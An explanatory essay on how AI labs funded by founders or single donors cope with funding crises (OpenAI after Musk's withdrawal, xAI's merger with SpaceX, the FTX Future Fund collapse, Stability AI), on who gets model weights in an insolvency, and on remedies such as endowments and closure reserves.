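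Musk then suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of $1 billion. The staff did not want to work there, and he left the board in February 2018. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) quotes Altman as later saying OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got slightly less than half. Its donors included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

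These donors kept OpenAI running, but by December 2018 Altman expected its money to last about two more years. Musk replied that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Nobody was offering gifts of that size, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could take money from investors and capped their returns.

OpenAI's staff and safety work survived the crisis fairly well. It had 55 employees in July 2017 and about 100 in March 2019, including a safety team, and it kept its models. But OpenAI did not keep its promise to remain a pure nonprofit. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the new structure let the board cancel all investors' equity if safety required it, but OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns in 2025. Musk's lawsuit over the change failed because he sued too late.

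OpenAI would have struggled to collect the rest of Musk's money, because a commitment of "as much as" $1 billion only sets a maximum, and the $38 million he gave is within it. His withdrawal also shows that a donor can hold a lab to account by refusing to pay. Musk says he stopped paying because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, while they say he did it to get control. In either case, the lab came to depend on investors instead of one donor.

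### SpaceX pays xAI's bills, February 2026

xAI was founder-controlled but not founder-financed, and its merger with SpaceX on 2 February 2026 shows how a founder with a second company can extend a lab's runway. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies.

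The next table covers SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and the social network X. The figures come from the investor Tunguz, Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, Fortune and SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Period | AI capital spending | Share of SpaceX's total | AI segment's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 61% | $6.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | 76% | $2.5 billion |
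| Second quarter of 2026 | $15.8 billion | 86% | $1.3 billion |

Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* concludes that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, was in effect subsidising xAI. Starlink could not have done this alone, because its 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion was smaller than the AI segment's loss, even before counting spending on new data centres. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, to $15.85 billion. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted a little over five months.

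SpaceX then raised $75 billion from the public in June, in the largest share offering in history. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company burned $16 billion in the second quarter. At that pace, the $75 billion would last only about 14 months. The people paying for xAI were therefore largely public shareholders, who cannot outvote Musk.

The finances improved in the third quarter. Gerut reports that the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, including money from computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. The whole company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion but had capital spending of $19.6 billion, seven times as much. Analysts expect annual capital spending to reach $197.4 billion in 2028. Leasing could help safety a little because it brings in money that does not depend on releasing another model.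 It also means that the lab's rivals now help fund it.

Most of xAI's co-founders left after the merger, between February and late March, including Jimmy Ba, who had led its safety work. Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares, complained to regulators that SpaceX's IPO filing mentioned neither the departures nor the rebuilding, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI kept its models and released a larger one, Grok 4.5, in July.

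### The FTX Future Fund collapses, November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth consisted mainly of his stakes in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and in Alameda Research. In February 2022, he started the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. By that autumn, it had committed about $160 million. Fortune (2022) lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to do good using evidence, and $15 million for Longview, which advises donors.

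FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting, some grantees never received the money they expected, and others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

#### Why grantees might have to repay

American bankruptcy law lets a failed company recover some payments so that its creditors share the loss more fairly. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* mentions payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. A separate rule covers payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy, if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. Charities are especially exposed to this rule because a donor receives nothing of financial value for a gift. The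 Future Fund was nine months old when FTX collapsed, so all its grants fell within the two years.

FTX also had two years after the filing to bring claims. It had made no formal demand to the fund's grantees by early 2023, but a careful charity could not assume it would keep the money. A safety group with a $2 million grant might already have hired five researchers. If it kept paying them, it might later owe FTX money it had already spent, but if it stopped, the work would end even though FTX might never make a claim.

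Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited applications from people who had lost grants. This helped, but most of Open Philanthropy's own money came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

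#### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX had also put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic did not have to repay the money because it had given FTX shares in exchange. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. Now that Anthropic is listed, the shares would be worth many times that.

Bankman-Fried's ruin therefore threatened small nonprofits more than it did Anthropic, the lab he had invested in. It changed who owned part of Anthropic without changing who ran it, reportedly because his shares carried no votes. But if a founder with a controlling stake went bankrupt, creditors could force a sale of the shares, and control might pass to the buyer or, if the shares lost their extra votes when sold, to the other shareholders.

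### Stability AI runs short of cash, 2023–2024

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and kept most of its votes after taking outside money. In October 2022, the company raised $101 million from Coatue, Lightspeed and other investors. *Instability at Stability AI* reports that it projected $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs for 2023. The $101 million would have covered the difference for about eight and a half months.

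*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes how relations between Mostaque and the two investors turned bitter within months. Coatue pressed him to resign in 2023 but could not outvote him. He resigned in March 2024, although he still had enough votes to stay, as Uber's founder did when he resigned in 2017. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes a mutiny by investors and an exodus of staff before he left. Mostaque said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI.

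Several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion left that month, and some soon started a competitor, Black Forest Labs. Stability cut about a tenth of its remaining staff in April. New investors rescued it in June with about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million in unpaid bills. Stability's debts had given cloud companies considerable power over it by then, but those companies wanted to be paid.

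Stability had published its main models, so they would have stayed in circulation whatever happened to the company, and someone would still have had to deal with their faults. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a public dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion contained images of child abuse. A company that is losing staff and missing payments will find it hard to investigate such a problem, retrain a model and persuade people to stop using the old one.

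### Who gets the model weights in an insolvency

An unpublished model would raise a harder question, because a failed lab can sell the weights. No court seems to have ruled on the sale of a dangerous model, so the answer has to come from general insolvency law.

When an American company enters bankruptcy, everything it owns becomes part of an estate that exists mainly to pay its creditors. If the company is closing, a trustee sells the property. If it is trying to reorganize, its managers usually stay in charge under court supervision. Either way, creditors must be told of a major sale and given a chance to object. A lender whose loan is secured by the model's weights can bid the unpaid debt instead of cash, and may end up owning the model.

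A bankruptcy trustee has a duty to raise money for creditors, which makes the highest bidder the obvious buyer. Deleting a dangerous model would destroy an asset the trustee could sell, and publishing it would greatly reduce its price. If a rival offered $300 million for the weights and a research institute with better security offered $50 million, the trustee would need a good legal reason to choose the institute.

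The lab's promises might not hold if it goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can reject a contract that is still running, which usually leaves the other party with a claim for money alongside the other creditors. A special share that gave an outside body a veto over releases might also fail, because a court can normally approve a sale of assets without a shareholder vote.

Public safety laws limit what a bankruptcy trustee can do. In 1986, the US Supreme Court ruled that trustees could not abandon property contaminated with toxic oil if doing so violated state laws that protected the public. Regulators can also keep enforcing such laws during a bankruptcy. But these limits may not stop a lab from selling a dangerous model's weights to an American buyer, because no American statute clearly forbids it.

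A foreign buyer would face more obstacles, because the US government can block foreign purchases that threaten national security. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, a Chinese company bought most of the business, but an American company took over A123's government contracts. Britain can also block the sale of AI businesses on security grounds. Apart from that limit, an English administrator works for the creditors, as an American trustee does.

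If a bankrupt company's sale of personal data would break its privacy policy, an American court can appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale, a safeguard that model weights lack. A court appointed an ombudsman in the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki, then bought the business for $305 million. The founder of a failed lab might buy back its weights in the same way, without taking on most of its debts.

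Nonprofit labs have somewhat better protection. Creditors generally cannot force a charity into bankruptcy, and a charity that files voluntarily must still obey the state laws that limit transfers of charitable property. An attorney general could object to a sale that conflicted with the charity's purpose.

The riskiest time may come before any of these rules apply. A lab running out of cash may lose its security staff first, while people it has not paid still have access to its systems. If someone copies the weights during that time, a court cannot undo the copying by deciding who should own them.

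### Endowments, closure reserves and several funders

A founder can prepare for these outcomes while there is still money to spend. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| Remedy | What it costs the founder | Can the founder undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable endowment | About 20 times the yearly budget it supports | No, if independent trustees hold the money |
| Reserve for an orderly closure | Tens of millions of dollars for a small lab | Yes, if the lab holds the money; no, if an outside trustee does |
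| Several funders | Some influence over the lab | Partly, because the founder can withdraw only their own share |

An endowment would have protected OpenAI from Musk's change of mind, but it is a poor way to pay for frontier models. At a 5 per cent payout, a lab needs $10 billion to spend $500 million a year. If its costs double the next year, it needs another $10 billion. Endowing safety research is more realistic. The $155 million a year from a $3.1 billion endowment could pay for about 300 researchers at $500,000 each, including overheads, but would leave little for computing.

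The trustees should also sell the founder's shares and spread the money across many investments, or the endowment will fall with the founder's fortune. If the founder was already insolvent when making the gift, creditors may be able to recover it, as FTX's did. A lab with a permanent income no longer has to satisfy its founder or any other funder, so someone needs the power to remove its trustees.

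A closure reserve is much cheaper because it covers only a safe shutdown. American regulators similarly require owners of nuclear power stations to provide for the cost of dismantling them, often by paying into a fund the owners do not control. For a lab with 200 staff, $20 million would give each person $100,000 in severance, and another $30 million would pay 20 security specialists $500,000 a year for three years. The $50 million total is less than a fifth of the cost of a $280 million training run.

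Managers of a failing lab would be tempted to spend the reserve on one more model. An outside trustee should therefore hold it, under written terms that set when to release the money and whether to guard, transfer or delete the weights. Keeping the money in trust also makes it harder for creditors to claim. Creditors might still fight an instruction to delete a valuable model, so the founder would do better to agree on deletion terms with lenders before borrowing.

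Ai2 has gone furthest in diversifying its funding. It has $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, about $30 million a year, which GeekWire notes reduces Ai2's historic reliance on Allen's estate. This money became more useful once the estate's fund reportedly stopped giving Ai2 a general budget. Companies can also spread the cost, as DeepSeek did through an outside funding round that left its founder in control.

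If a lab has four equal funders instead of one, and each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of losing all the money falls from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The chance of losing at least a quarter of it rises to 34 per cent, so the lab would face smaller crises more often. These figures assume that the funders' fortunes are independent. OpenAI's donors in 2018 included people who had made their money in software, video games and cryptocurrency, and a crash in technology shares could have hurt several of them at once.

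The founder can also weaken this remedy by giving so much that nobody could replace the money. If the founder supplied only a quarter of the budget, the lab would have a fair chance of surviving their departure, and the rest would come from people who could refuse to pay for work they thought was dangerous.
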